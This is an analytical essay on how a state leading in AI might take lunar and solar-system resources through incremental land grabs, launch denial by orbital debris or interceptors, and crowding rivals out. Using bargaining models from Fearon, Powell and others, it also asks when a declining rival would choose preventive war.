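Altman counted 112 land grabs by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 cases in which a public threat made a state give up territory. Of these, 82 of the land grabs and two of the successful threats have occurred since 1945. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* points out that the 112 grabs came from 84 separate cases, because in 28 cases the victim immediately tried to retake the land and Altman counted the attempt as another grab. The figures also omit private threats and conquests by brute force, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990.

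Most of these grabs did not start a war, but victims often resisted. In another dataset, only about a third of victims held back at first, and most attempts to reverse a grab succeeded. Altman's later book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), the book shows that miscalculated faits accomplis have caused many of the wars since 1945.

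The risk of war also adds up. If each slice independently had a one-in-ten chance of starting a war, taking ten slices would carry about a 65 percent chance of starting at least one.

Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, finds that states have increasingly targeted places with few people and no garrison, where seizing land is less likely to lead to war. He concludes that states now avoid aggression that is likely to cause a war, but have not given up taking territory. The Moon's south pole has no people and no garrison, so it looks like a very safe target.

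An empty place can still be worth fighting for. In early 1999, Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain posts near Kargil in Kashmir that Indian troops had left for the winter. Nobody lived there, but the heights overlooked a road that supplied Indian forces farther north. India fought for about two months to get the posts back and lost more than 500 soldiers, although both countries had tested nuclear weapons the year before. A few sunlit ridges on the Moon could also matter because of their position.

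A successful small step can also mislead the state that takes it. In 1976, Argentina set up a station on Southern Thule, an uninhabited island in the South Atlantic that Britain claimed, and said it was for science. Britain protested but left the station alone for more than five years. In 1982, Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, expecting Britain to accept that as well, and lost the war that followed. Russia took Crimea in 2014 with very little fighting, then made a similar misjudgement in 2022, when its attempt to take Kyiv began the largest war in Europe since 1945.

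### Why a rival might give way

*Salami Tactics* (Maass 2021) finds, using a model, that taking territory in small steps is most tempting when the rival would lose a lot by retaliating, the gain is easy to take and hard to reverse, and the rival has little fear of further grabs even though the state taking the territory expects to make more.

His main example is how the United States took Florida from Spain. In 1810, President Madison sent an agent to encourage rebels in West Florida, then annexed the area around Baton Rouge a month after they captured its fort. In 1812, about 80 men calling themselves "Patriots" seized Amelia Island, off Florida's Atlantic coast. Madison disowned the American agent who led them, but told Georgia's governor not to make them give the island back. Six years later, General Andrew Jackson captured nearly all the remaining Spanish forts, and President Monroe said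 Jackson had exceeded his orders. Spain was losing its empire elsewhere and was too weak to fight a war, so it agreed to give up Florida in 1819.

In return, the United States promised Spain that it would respect the border with Spanish Mexico. John Quincy Adams negotiated that promise, and six years later, as president, he told his envoy to newly independent Mexico to ask about moving the border.

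Adams's change of mind illustrates a commitment problem, in which a state cannot convince others that it will keep a promise once it is stronger. Two states could avoid a dangerous seizure by agreeing how to divide the land, but the agreement offers little protection if one of them can still seize the rest.

Maass also finds that a state may go ahead even when it expects punishment, as long as the gain is large and hard to reverse. Russia annexed Crimea even though it could foresee sanctions. An AI leader that expected its industry to outgrow the rest of the world would have even less reason to fear sanctions.

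It may seem that a rival would resist the first slice if it could see where the rest would lead. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, shows that this is not necessarily true. In his model, one state announces a new division of territory each year, and its rival either accepts it or goes to war. Whoever has more territory is more likely to win. If the rival cares equally about every unit of territory, the largest new share it will accept satisfies

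p(x₀) + C(1 − δ) = (1 − δ)x₁ + δp(x₁)

Here x₀ is the first state's present share, x₁ is its new share, and p(x) is its chance of winning a war when its share is x. C is the cost of war to the rival, as a fraction of everything at stake, and δ is how much the rival values next year compared with this year.

Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, so p(x) = x. The equation then becomes x₁ − x₀ = C(1 − δ). If war would do the rival damage worth a fifth of everything at stake, and the rival values next year at 90 percent of this year, the first state can take 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or two percentage points, every year. If it starts with half the territory, it will have everything after 25 years. The rival knows this from the beginning but never fights, because delaying the war by a year is always worth as much to it as the two points it loses.

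War becomes possible when a single step brings a jump in power. Suppose taking a mountain pass would raise the first state's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent. With the same numbers, the rival would lose about nine points by giving up the pass and gain only two by avoiding war for a year, so it would fight to keep the pass. The first state might stop short of the pass, leaving the border where it is, or it might decide that taking the pass was worth a war.

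In the model, both states know how strong they are and how much a war would harm them. Real governments often get this wrong, so they can end up fighting over a slice that neither thought was worth a war.

### Island-building in the South China Sea

China's artificial islands are the main modern example of salami tactics. China, Vietnam, the Philippines, Malaysia, Brunei and Taiwan all claim some or all of the Spratly Islands, which are reefs and tiny islands in the South China Sea. China occupied its first reefs there in 1988, when a clash with Vietnam at Johnson South Reef killed 64 Vietnamese. In 1995, the Philippines discovered Chinese structures on Mischief Reef. China said they were shelters for fishermen.

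In December 2013, China began dredging sand and piling it onto seven of the reefs it held. By late 2015, it had created about 3,200 acres (13 square kilometres) of land. The US Defense Department calculated that China had built up 17 times as much land in 20 months as all the other claimants in 40 years. President Xi Jinping said in September 2015 that China did not intend to militarise the islands, but by 2018 it had reportedly installed missiles on three of them. Those three now also have runways about 3 km long.

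The other states responded without trying to remove the islands. The Philippines had brought a legal case in 2013, and in 2016 an international tribunal ruled that China's claim to historic rights over the sea's resources had no legal basis. China rejected the ruling. The United States sent a destroyer past one of the new islands in October 2015 and has sent ships on many similar voyages since. Vietnam copied China, and by 2025 had created more than half as much land in the Spratlys as China had. Chinese coastguard ships have rammed Philippine boats and fired water cannon at them, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb in a clash in 2024, but no war has started.

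The National Interest's *South China Sea* argues that whether a state responds to a land grab at once or waits depends on how valuable the territory is and how visible the grab was. Everyone could follow the dredging in satellite photographs, but nobody reversed it, so visibility alone was not enough. Before the dredging, high tide covered three of the reefs and left only small rocks showing on the other four. The United States could lose access to all seven without becoming much weaker.

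China has had less success where another country already had people in place. In 1999, the Philippines deliberately ran an old warship aground on Second Thomas Shoal, and it has kept a few marines aboard since. China has harassed the boats that supply them but has not removed the ship. The marines act as a tripwire, a force too small to win a battle but whose loss would be hard for its government to ignore. In slides published by the research firm NSI (2018), Altman describes tripwires as often the best way to deter faits accomplis. Altman also warns that putting one in place can itself be a provocation.

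Nobody has a presence on the Moon's best ridges that would trigger a military response if attacked. A rival could put a robot there as a deterrent, but losing a robot would anger voters much less than losing a crew.

### From a survey to a self-expanding industry

An AI-leading state could build up its position in space through six steps, each with a reasonable explanation.

| Step | Reason the leader could give | Effect on rivals |
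|---|---|---|
| Survey | Science and safer landings | The leader knows best where the ice and light are |
| Research station | Science | The leader fills one good site |
| Safety zone | Protection from dust and collisions | Rivals are asked to coordinate before landing nearby |
| Power plant | Reliable electricity for the station | The leader's panels cover the best-lit ground |
| Mining | Water, fuel and metal for the base | The leader needs fewer supplies from Earth |
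| Self-expanding industry | Lower costs | The leader's output can grow without more launches |

Space agencies have surveyed the Moon for decades without serious complaint. Hardly anyone objected, either, when Japan's space agency and NASA kept the small asteroid samples their spacecraft brought back, a few grams from Hayabusa2 and about 120 grams from OSIRIS-REx.

A research station on a lunar peak of eternal light could lawfully keep other states off the peak for as long as it operated. *The Peaks of Eternal Light* (Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of a solar telescope, and estimates that such peaks cover only about one square kilometre in total. Existing technology would be enough to put a telescope on one.

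The duty to consider others' interests applies to the telescope's owner too, and a rival could ask why the research needed that particular peak. Panels on tall masts could also collect almost constant sunlight from lower ground nearby. But the rival would have to argue about radio interference or dust, or else land on the peak anyway, which could make it look like the aggressor.

A safety zone would cover more ground. In a tabletop exercise set in 2029, a fictional Indian company, Chandra Ltd., landed near Shackleton crater and declared a 50-kilometre safety zone. If 50 kilometres was the radius, the zone would have covered about 7,850 square kilometres. An American and a Chinese company had already announced plans to land in the same area. Three researchers who helped run the exercise describe it in Georgia Tech's *The United States Should Act Now to Mitigate Conflict Escalation* (2025).

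The Indian team called the zone a technical necessity. The American team found it useful but worried that such declarations could become territorial claims in practice. The Chinese and Russian teams rejected it, mainly because they did not want a private company to set a precedent. The exercise produced no clear rules, and the researchers concluded that an unchallenged act can change what states regard as lawful. American experts played every team, so the results are weak evidence of what China or Russia would do. Many participants thought the reaction could have been very different if the company had been American, Russian or Chinese.

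An AI-leading state would probably rely on companies for much of this work, but it could not easily disown them as Madison disowned his agent in Florida. Space law makes a state responsible for what its companies do, and a lunar mine would need years of official permits. But if its robots crossed into another state's zone, the leading state could blame a software fault.

Small encounters would still be risky. Maass suggests that because states rely on patrols at sea and in space, with few physical barriers between them, accidental escalation may be more likely there than on land. Two governments might both be willing to accept a new power plant but still end up in a crisis because one's spacecraft hit the other's during an inspection.

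### Could the early steps be hidden?

A leader could skip some of the excuses if nobody noticed what it was building. According to the forum essay on asteroids, a state or company could present the start of a Dyson swarm as an asteroid mine. The swarm's solar collectors could stay near the asteroid, apparently to power the mining. They would be thin enough to be nearly invisible from Earth when edge-on, and the Sun's glare would hide any work on the far side of the solar system. The essay gives this only about a 20 percent chance of working, and even then not for long.

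Even that may be too high for a project started from scratch. Apollo employed about 400,000 people at its peak, and developing this technology would probably take a bigger programme. Rivals would see the factories and the hiring, and missile-warning satellites would detect the launches.

Hiding the collectors would be hard too. A collector has to face the Sun to work, so it would be edge-on to Earth only at certain points in its orbit. A rival could also look from elsewhere in space, as NASA did in 2011, when its two STEREO probes let it see the whole Sun, including the far side. The collectors would also give off heat. If they caught a thousandth of the Sun's light, they and the machines they powered would eventually radiate about two million times as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

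The leader could more easily hide what an industry was for. A large mine and the first stage of a self-expanding industry might have the same diggers, furnaces and robots, and the leader might not have decided which one it wanted. The best clue would be the cargo sent from Earth, because in the lunar model by Metzger and colleagues, later generations of machines need less and less of it. A rival should therefore worry if the amount of machinery on the Moon kept rising while deliveries from Earth fell. But by then the leader might need only a few more years of building before its industry became dominant.

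### When the steps become a leap

In the South China Sea, China could decide how much land to add each year, but a self-expanding industry grows by a larger amount each year unless its owner holds it back.

Suppose two rivals have equal, unchanging economies on Earth, and one of them also has a space industry 1 percent as large as its home economy. If that industry doubles every year, the leader's share of their combined output rises from about 50 to 54 percent in four years, by less than two points each year. It then rises by about three, five and seven points in the next three years. The rival in the example based on Fearon's model, which would accept a rise of two points a year, would tolerate the first four years of growth and fight in the fifth. Nuclear weapons would make this less clear-cut, since a state's chance of surviving a war does not depend only on its output.

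If the industry doubled every month, the leader's share would go from 50 to 98 percent in a year. Governments may not be able to react that quickly. After China began dredging to build new islands, the United States took 22 months to send a warship past one of them. In that time, an industry that doubled every year would become between three and four times as large, and one that doubled every month about four million times as large.

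The first five steps therefore favour the leader. The sites are remote and empty, each step has a peaceful use, and a rival that objected to one telescope or mine would seem to be overreacting. But the last step could bring the kind of jump in power that makes war possible in Fearon's model. A rival that understood this would have reason to object earlier, while the leader was still only building a power plant or a mine.

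The leader could try to avoid a confrontation by growing slowly. At two percentage points a year, it would need 24 years to raise its share from 50 to 98 percent. The American lead in AI has recently been a matter of months, so the leader's rivals would probably have self-expanding industries long before then.

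## Could the first state in space keep the others out?

An AI-leading state that reached space first but didn't keep others out would have to share it. By the head-start formula, a lead of a few months would bring a larger share of the solar system, but the leader would get nearly all of it only if industry there doubled every month or two. Exclusion, which means preventing other states from reaching or using space resources, would let the leader take almost everything even if its industry grew slowly. But shooting down rivals' rockets to keep them out would be an attack, so the plan would no longer be peaceful.

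### Who can reach orbit now

The United States already dominates access to orbit by weight. In the latest count for 2026 in *Satellite statistics*, from Jonathan's Space Pages, it accounted for 1,811 of 2,121 tonnes of payload, or 85 percent, compared with 10 percent for China and 3 percent for Russia. The American share was also 85 percent in 2025.

The gap in the number of launches is smaller. BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* (2026) counts 81 launches in the second quarter of 2026, 47 of them American and 26 Chinese.

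SpaceX accounts for most of the American lead. It carried 2,330 tonnes to orbit in 2025, 81 percent of the world total, according to Kadoa's *SpaceX Launches More Mass to Orbit Than the Rest of the World* (2026). The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge estimates its share at about 75 percent. Even the lower figure may exceed the East India Company's share of shipping between Europe and Asia in the 1820s, which was around 72 percent.

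Starship could widen the lead. It first reached orbit on 28 September 2026. On its next flight, in November, it released 26 satellites and returned after about 22 and a half hours. The launch tower caught it in its mechanical arms, the first such catch of a Starship upper stage, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026). SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster too, but called off the attempt and brought it down in the Gulf of Mexico. The company has recovered three boosters of an older version and reused two, but has not recovered any of the current version, according to Dinner's *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* (2026).

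In Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying, and whether the country could then "pull up the ladder" and lock its rivals out.

The 99 percent figure is plausible. If SpaceX made all 145 Starship flights a year now approved at American sites, each carrying 150 tonnes, and other countries stayed at their 2025 level of about 480 tonnes, the American share would be 98 percent. Reaching 99 percent would take about 320 full flights a year.

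Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, expected faster progress. In 2025 he forecast that the company alone might reach 98 percent of orbital payloads in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk says SpaceX could control nearly all orbital payloads by 2027* (2025). That looks too early for a rocket that had been to orbit twice by mid-November 2026. Other countries are improving too. The OECD's *Shifting market dynamics in the space economy* reports that China recovered the booster of an orbital rocket for the first time in 2026, catching it in a net at sea.

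Even a 99 percent share would not keep rivals out, because they could still launch as much as before. China's 2026 total had already reached 214 tonnes, more than the larger version of Metzger and colleagues' lunar industry would need. To exclude China, the leader would have to stop Chinese rockets or make them useless.

### Could debris close the way out?

Launch denial means making it impossible or too costly for others to send craft through Earth orbit. A state could attempt it by filling low orbit with debris, since a piece of metal a few millimetres across can destroy a spacecraft at orbital speed. The state could first send self-sustaining machines to the Moon, then spread debris behind them and become the only one with access to the rest of the solar system.

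Moorhouse worked out how well this would succeed in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025). The number of fatal collisions to expect on one launch is

E = nσvT

Here n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the rocket's cross-section, v is the speed at which fragments hit it, and T is the time it spends among them. The chance of getting through is e⁻ᴱ.

Fragments this small are too hard to track to count directly, so Moorhouse estimates the danger from how often satellites fail. An average satellite with a cross-section of one square metre has a one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 chance of a fatal hit each year, which is about 10⁻¹¹ hits per square metre per second. A rocket with a cross-section of 100 square metres crosses the crowded zone in about 500 seconds, so the expected number of fatal hits is 10⁻¹¹ × 100 × 500 = 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one loss in two million launches.

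The risk is tiny because the rocket is exposed for only eight minutes, while a satellite stays in the crowded zone for years. For the same reason, an accident that ruined low orbit for satellites might have little effect on a rocket on its way to the Moon. The most feared accident is Kessler syndrome, a chain reaction in which each collision makes fragments that cause more collisions. In a very pessimistic case, Moorhouse assumes that orbit becomes 500,000 times more dangerous than it is today. A launch would then face an average of 0.25 fatal hits and have a 78 percent chance of getting through. An operator would need about 1.28 launches for each success, which raises the cost by 28 percent, not counting the lost cargo.

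Deliberate debris could be much worse, because its maker could choose the ideal fragment size. If every particle is a millimetre across and any hit is fatal, the expected number of hits per launch is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ for each kilogram of debris in orbit. Ten expected hits per launch would be close to a blockade, since a rival would need about 15,000 launches for an even chance of getting one through. The formula gives about 60,000 tonnes of debris for this, though Moorhouse says about 6,000. The larger figure is 400 full Starship loads, or 19 times the mass the world put into orbit in 2025. Launching it would cost $60 billion at $1,000 per kilogram.

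A rival could defeat such a blockade with better shields. Spacecraft already use a thin outer sheet that shatters a fast particle into a spray, which a second wall some distance behind can absorb. Moorhouse calculates that an aluminium second wall 0.66 cm thick would stop a two-gram fragment travelling at 10 km a second, and the walls of rocket tanks are already about half a centimetre thick. If shields stopped 99 percent of the particles, the expected number of damaging hits per launch would fall from ten to 0.1, and about nine launches in ten would succeed. To offset this, the attacker would have to put 100 times as much debris into orbit, unless it found a material that went through the shields without breaking up.

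The attacker would also have to keep adding debris, since small particles soon fall back into the atmosphere, and it could not do this secretly. Debris spreads around the Earth within months, so nobody can aim it at one country's launches, and the attacker's own rockets and satellites would face it too.

An attacker that took the debris from the Moon would still need vehicles with engines to carry it, just as it would from Earth. Lifting a kilogram off the Moon takes only about 2.8 million joules, compared with 32 million to put one in low Earth orbit from the ground. But a rock thrown from the Moon swings past the Earth and out again. Slowing it by repeated dips into the upper atmosphere would take three to six months, and Moorhouse expects that nearly all of a load of sand would be lost on the way.

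Debris is therefore a poor way to stop spacecraft from leaving Earth, even though it is effective at destroying satellites. Moorhouse did not study weapons that hit rockets as they rise, but notes that these could be far more effective.

### What interceptors in orbit could stop

The United States is already planning weapons of this kind, though for missile defence. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a system, now called Golden Dome, that would include space-based interceptors. These are satellites designed to ram a ballistic missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases its warheads and decoys.

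The main difficulty is that satellites in low orbit keep moving. At any moment, most interceptors are far from any given launch site, so a defender needs many in orbit to have one within reach. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026) estimated how many it would need. The table gives their results for the interceptor they consider most feasible, assuming the defender takes 30 seconds to detect a launch and decide what to do.

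| Target | Interceptors needed | Initial cost | Replacement cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fast-burning North Korean missiles | 5,646 | $24 billion | $5 billion |
| 110 missiles in one Chinese silo field | 27,319 | $118 billion | $24 billion |
| 34 heavy Russian missiles | 2,646 | $11 billion | $2 billion |

These figures assume one interceptor per missile, so a defender who expected some to miss would need about twice as many. They also assume that each interceptor costs $1.3 million, while comparable American weapons now cost at least $27 million each. The Russian case looks cheap partly because it allows the interceptor to arrive after the missile has released many of its warheads. In every case, about a fifth of the satellites would need replacing each year.

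An opponent could cheaply make the system more expensive. Physicists have estimated that a missile only 5 percent heavier could finish burning in 100 seconds. China could also launch cheap unarmed rockets to make the system waste its interceptors. Lair and colleagues conclude that the system is a poor choice for American security.

Space launches would be easier to stop than missiles. A missile can be designed to burn faster, leaving less time to intercept it, but this is much harder for a rocket lifting tonnes of cargo to orbit. Starship's first burn takes about eight minutes, compared with about three for the Chinese missiles in the table. In the model, the number of interceptors needed falls with the square of the time available, so stopping a rocket like Starship would take only about an eighth as many as stopping one of those missiles. Rockets also leave one at a time from known sites.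 China made 93 launches in 2025, according to BryceTech, or about one every four days. An interceptor system might therefore be able to stop China's space programme even if it were far too small to stop a Chinese nuclear attack.

Lair and colleagues also consider a system that responds within 15 seconds. Such a system would leave almost no time for a human decision and might attack peaceful launches by accident.

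A blockade would still have to be close to perfect, because self-copying machines need so few launches. The smaller version of the lunar industry needs about 48 tonnes in orbit, which two of China's largest current rockets could carry. If interceptors stopped nine launches in ten and China tried 20 times, it would have about a 60 percent chance of getting at least two through. Interceptors designed for rising rockets also could not stop machines that had already reached the Moon.

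Each interception would be an open attack on another state's property. An essay on space warfare by the venture-capital firm a16z lists stopping enemies from launching rockets as one aim of a space war, and calls it controversial because many of the rockets are commercial. A leading state that did this in peacetime would be starting a war in space, whatever happened on Earth.

### Why a launch blockade threatens nuclear deterrence

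Nuclear powers deter one another by being able to strike back after an attack. An American shield might fail completely against 110 missiles launched together, yet still stop the few that survived an American first strike. China would have reason to fear this shield even if the United States said it was only for space rockets, since a satellite that can hit a space rocket can also hit a missile. At a Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance discussion of space-based interceptors (2025), one speaker said that defensive and offensive fire had become impossible to tell apart.

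A thick enough cloud of debris would have a similar effect, because long-range missiles spend most of their flight at the same altitudes as satellites. It could also destroy the satellites that warn of missile launches.

Neither method would disarm a rival, because China and Russia could still use bombers, cruise missiles and hypersonic gliders, which stay in the atmosphere for most or all of their flight. But losing even part of its deterrent could alarm a government, and a leading state that closed off space would threaten both its rivals' present security and their future wealth.

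Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but not use it. This seems reasonable as long as using it would mean shooting at a nuclear power, and Golden Dome gives the government a separate reason to build it. But if the United States holds back, rivals could still reach space, and the leader would have to share. Rivals would not be greatly reassured either, because a later president could decide to use the capability. This is another commitment problem, since the United States cannot easily promise never to use a weapon that it keeps in orbit.

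### The argument for controlling low orbit

In *Astropolitik* (2002), Everett Dolman, who taught strategy to US Air Force officers, argued for using such a capability. He adapted an idea from the British geographer Halford Mackinder, who argued in 1919 that whoever ruled Eastern Europe could go on to command the world. In Dolman's version, whoever controls low Earth orbit controls the space around the Earth and can dominate the Earth from there.

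Dolman's argument starts with the difficulty of escaping Earth's gravity. To reach low orbit, a rocket must gain about 9.4 km a second, counting what it loses to drag and gravity. Leaving Earth altogether takes only about another 3.2 km a second, so about three-quarters of the total is needed just to reach low orbit. A state with weapons already in orbit could attack rivals' rockets during this slow climb, while rivals would have to launch from the ground to reach its satellites.

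Dolman proposed that the United States leave the Outer Space Treaty, replace it with a system that allowed property in space, and use weapons in low orbit to keep out other states' military forces while allowing peaceful traffic. He thought the world could trust the United States with this power because it is a liberal democracy, and that the United States should act before a less friendly state did.

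Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, rejects this in *Dark Skies* (2020). He argues that a state able to control the Earth from orbit would be close to a world government that people on the ground could do little to restrain. Its constitution would do little to protect foreigners and might not survive so much power. Deudney also regards long-range missiles as space weapons, since they travel through space, and would rather limit them by agreement than put more weapons in orbit.

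Bleddyn Bowen, a British scholar of space warfare, doubts that the plan would work. In *War in Space* (2020), he compares Earth orbit to a coastline, where ships are within range of guns on the shore. States on the ground can jam, blind or destroy satellites, so control of orbit is likely to be partial and temporary, as control of the sea usually is. Rockets can also leave from many places and in many directions, so orbit has no narrow passage like the Strait of Gibraltar that a small force could close.

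Bowen's objection is more persuasive at present prices. Lair and colleagues cite a 1990 study from Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, in which small ground-launched weapons had a cost advantage of about 40 to one over undefended interceptors in orbit. An industrial explosion could reverse that advantage if robots made millions of interceptors from lunar metal. Dolman's plan would then be more practical, and Deudney's warning about unchecked power would matter more than Bowen's doubts.

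Dolman's distinction between military and peaceful traffic would also be hard to maintain. A state that kept weapons out would have to decide which cargoes were harmless, and it could not be sure that a robot factory was. The AI-leading state could honestly describe its policy as arms control and still refuse every launch that might let a rival catch up.

### Crowding others out without force

A leader could make space less useful to others simply by getting there first, starting with access to rockets. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX is crowding rivals off the rockets they depend on*, SpaceX flies its own satellites first while competitors wait, and the price of a Falcon 9 launch has risen from about $54 million in 2013 to $74 million. This is legal, but it mainly affects companies and friendly countries that buy American launches. It could hurt China and Russia least, because they have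 their own rockets, and they are also the states most likely to challenge an American lead.

Orbits can also fill up. Doubling the number of objects in low orbit makes collisions about four times as frequent, because there are twice as many objects and each has twice as many others to hit. Moorhouse models this with the equation

dN/dt = L − λN + βN²

where N is the number of objects, L is the number launched each year, λ is the fraction that leaves orbit each year, and β measures how readily collisions create more objects. If N passes λ/β, the number keeps growing even after launches stop. With one published set of values (λ = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶), this happens at 50,000 objects, or two and a half times the 20,000 with which Moorhouse starts the model.

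SpaceX alone has more than 11,000 satellites in low orbit. A leader that put up tens of thousands more could use most of the remaining safe room, and a follower would have to accept a greater risk of collision or a worse orbit. Low orbit could hold many more satellites, however, if they avoided collisions better or if operators removed them promptly at the end of their lives.

States already share one crowded orbit. A satellite about 35,800 km above the equator stays over the same place on Earth, so this ring is valuable for communications. In 1976 eight countries on the equator claimed the parts above their territory, and the space powers ignored the claims. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, now registers positions and radio frequencies there, mostly in the order that countries apply. A country that doesn't use its place within seven years loses it, and the agency reserves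 some capacity for latecomers. The rules work partly because each user needs everyone else's satellites to stay off its frequencies, but an AI leader's solar collectors would not need that cooperation.

The first state to build on the Moon could occupy good ground and also block its neighbours' sunlight. At the poles the Sun never rises more than about 1.5 degrees above the horizon, so every object casts a shadow at least 37 times as long as it is tall. A wall of solar panels 100 metres high would shade flat ground 3.7 km away, and its shadow would sweep around the site once a month. A second station could put its panels higher or farther away, but either would cost more.

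The first state in space would also gain advantages that would delay a follower but not keep it out. Forethought lists several, including more chances to improve designs, better space robots, and material that doesn't have to be launched from Earth. The last could be the largest, since a follower would still depend on rockets from Earth.

A state could shut others out more completely by placing collectors around the Sun that shade any collectors farther out. Sunlight is nearly seven times as strong at Mercury's distance as at the Earth's, so a state could intercept the same share of the Sun's light there with about 15 percent of the collecting area. If its collectors surrounded the Sun at that distance, they would block all sunlight to everyone farther out.

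This would happen very late, though. A swarm that caught a thousandth of the Sun's light would already give its owner vastly more energy than humanity uses now, but it would take only a thousandth of the light from anyone behind it. Shading also favours whoever is closest to the Sun, which may not be whoever arrived first. A latecomer whose collectors could stand more heat could place them inside the leader's and catch the light first. To prevent that, the leader would have to fill the closest orbits its own collectors could survive, or go back to using force.

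## When would a rival go to war rather than fall behind?

A government that expects to be much weaker in a few years may choose to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists call this preventive war, and Jack Levy sums up its logic as "better now than later". The AI-leading state could therefore provoke a war on Earth even without blocking its rivals' launches, if they expected its industry in space to make it too powerful for them to resist.

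A rival could go to war even if it did not expect to be invaded. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that a declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once the other side is stronger. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, the United States did not fear an Iraqi invasion. Fearon argues that it fought to stop Iraq from controlling so much oil that it could drive hard bargains with countries that needed it. A state with most of the solar system's energy could drive much harder bargains over trade, technology or disputed territory such as Taiwan.

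### Why the two sides might not reach a deal

War harms everyone involved, so in principle two governments could agree on the outcome they expect from a war instead of fighting it. A forum essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, describes an imaginary country called Strongland that has an 80 percent chance of beating its neighbour, Weakville. If fighting would lose each country the equivalent of a tenth of the disputed prize, both would prefer any deal that gave Strongland between 70 and 90 percent of the prize.

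Fearon gives two main reasons why sensible governments might fight anyway. One is that each knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and may want to hide or exaggerate them. Before their war of 1904, Japan knew far more about Russia's forces in Asia than Russia knew about Japan's. Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work. Russia thought Japan would not dare to attack, so it refused to compromise. A government with a secret lead in AI would have the same difficulty, since proving the lead might help rivals copy it.

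The other reason is the commitment problem. A rising state would promise its rival a generous share of its future gains to avoid being attacked while it is still weak, but both governments know that it could later take that share back. The deal can fail even if neither is greedy and each understands the other's motives perfectly. Chadefaux shows with a model that the problem would disappear if they could bargain over the sources of power, but the leader would then have to agree to limit its own growth.

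A large advantage from striking first makes agreement even harder. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can trust the other to keep it. AI could put governments in this position if one sudden cyberattack could disable an enemy's forces. Fearon doubts that this advantage alone causes many wars, because even in July 1914 Europe's leaders did not think an attack was inevitable whatever the diplomats agreed.

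### When fighting now beats waiting

A simple version of Fearon's model gives a condition for preventive war. Suppose a rival will be weaker from next year on. It fights now if

p(1 − d) > (1 − δ) + δp′(1 − d)

Here p is the rival's chance of winning a war this year, and p′ is its chance from next year on. d is the share of everything at stake that a war would destroy. As in the model of small steps, δ is the weight the rival gives to next year.

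The left side is the value of war to the rival, which is its chance of winning multiplied by what is left afterwards. The right side is the most that peace can offer it. This year the leader could hand over everything at stake, which is worth 1 − δ. From next year on, the leader would concede only what the rival could get by fighting then, p′(1 − d).

Fearon assumes the rising state makes all the demands, so it keeps everything the two sides save by avoiding war. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) has the declining state make the offers, so the declining state keeps the savings. This replaces p′(1 − d) on the right side with d + p′(1 − d) and makes waiting more attractive. The table shows three cases with δ = 0.9, with values given as percentages of everything at stake.

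| Rival's chance of winning, this year and next | Share war destroys | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting, Fearon | Value of waiting, Powell | Does it fight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, then 10% | 20% | 40 | 17 | 35 | Yes |
| 50%, then 10% | 80% | 10 | 12 | 84 | No |
| 50%, then 45% | 20% | 40 | 42 | 60 | No |

The two versions give the same result here but can differ widely. If the rival's chance of winning is about to fall from 50 to 10 percent, Fearon's version makes war not worthwhile once it would destroy about 76 percent of everything, while in Powell's the threshold is about 24 percent. Real bargaining would probably fall somewhere between the two.

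How fast the rival falls behind matters more than how far. If it fell from 50 to 10 percent over eight years, at five points a year, the leader could offer it enough each year to make waiting worthwhile. Compensation is worth much less when power shifts within weeks, because the leader can make only a few weeks' worth of concessions before it is strong enough to stop.

In the earlier example, two states have equal economies on Earth, and the leading state also has a space industry 1 percent as large as its home economy. Suppose that each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined output, and that war would destroy a fifth of everything. If the space industry doubles every year, the rival's share falls from 50 to 8 percent in ten years, but Fearon's condition for war never holds. If the industry doubles every month, the rival fights after two months, when its share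 is still 49 percent.

The peaceful result requires the leader to give the rival 86 percent of everything at stake in the year of greatest danger. In Fearon's model of small steps, the rival got no such compensation and fought in the fifth year of annual doubling. The condition therefore identifies cases in which no offer could prevent war, but war remains possible in many others.

Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, shows that a fairly slow shift can also cause war if it continues for long enough, sometimes after a delay. In the example of monthly doubling, no single month's fall would make the rival fight under Powell's assumption. But the rival can foresee that its share will fall to 14 percent after nine months. Fighting at once would be worth more to it than waiting, even if the leader promised it everything until then.

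War between nuclear powers could destroy far more than a fifth of what they were fighting over. In Powell's version, a state with an even chance of winning would never start a war that destroyed a third or more, however much it expected to decline. The prospect of such destruction also protects the weaker side. If the leader had a 90 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy 80 percent of what was at stake, it could expect only 18 percent from fighting, so it would do better to accept any deal that gave its rival less than 82 percent.

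A nuclear power could therefore fall far behind in industry and still refuse bad terms, as long as its weapons worked. It would have more to fear if the leader threatened those weapons, for example with interceptors in orbit, than if the leader only grew rich.

Like the model of small steps, this one assumes that both governments know all the numbers. In reality, a rival might fight because it overestimated how fast it was declining, or wait too long because it thought it had years left.

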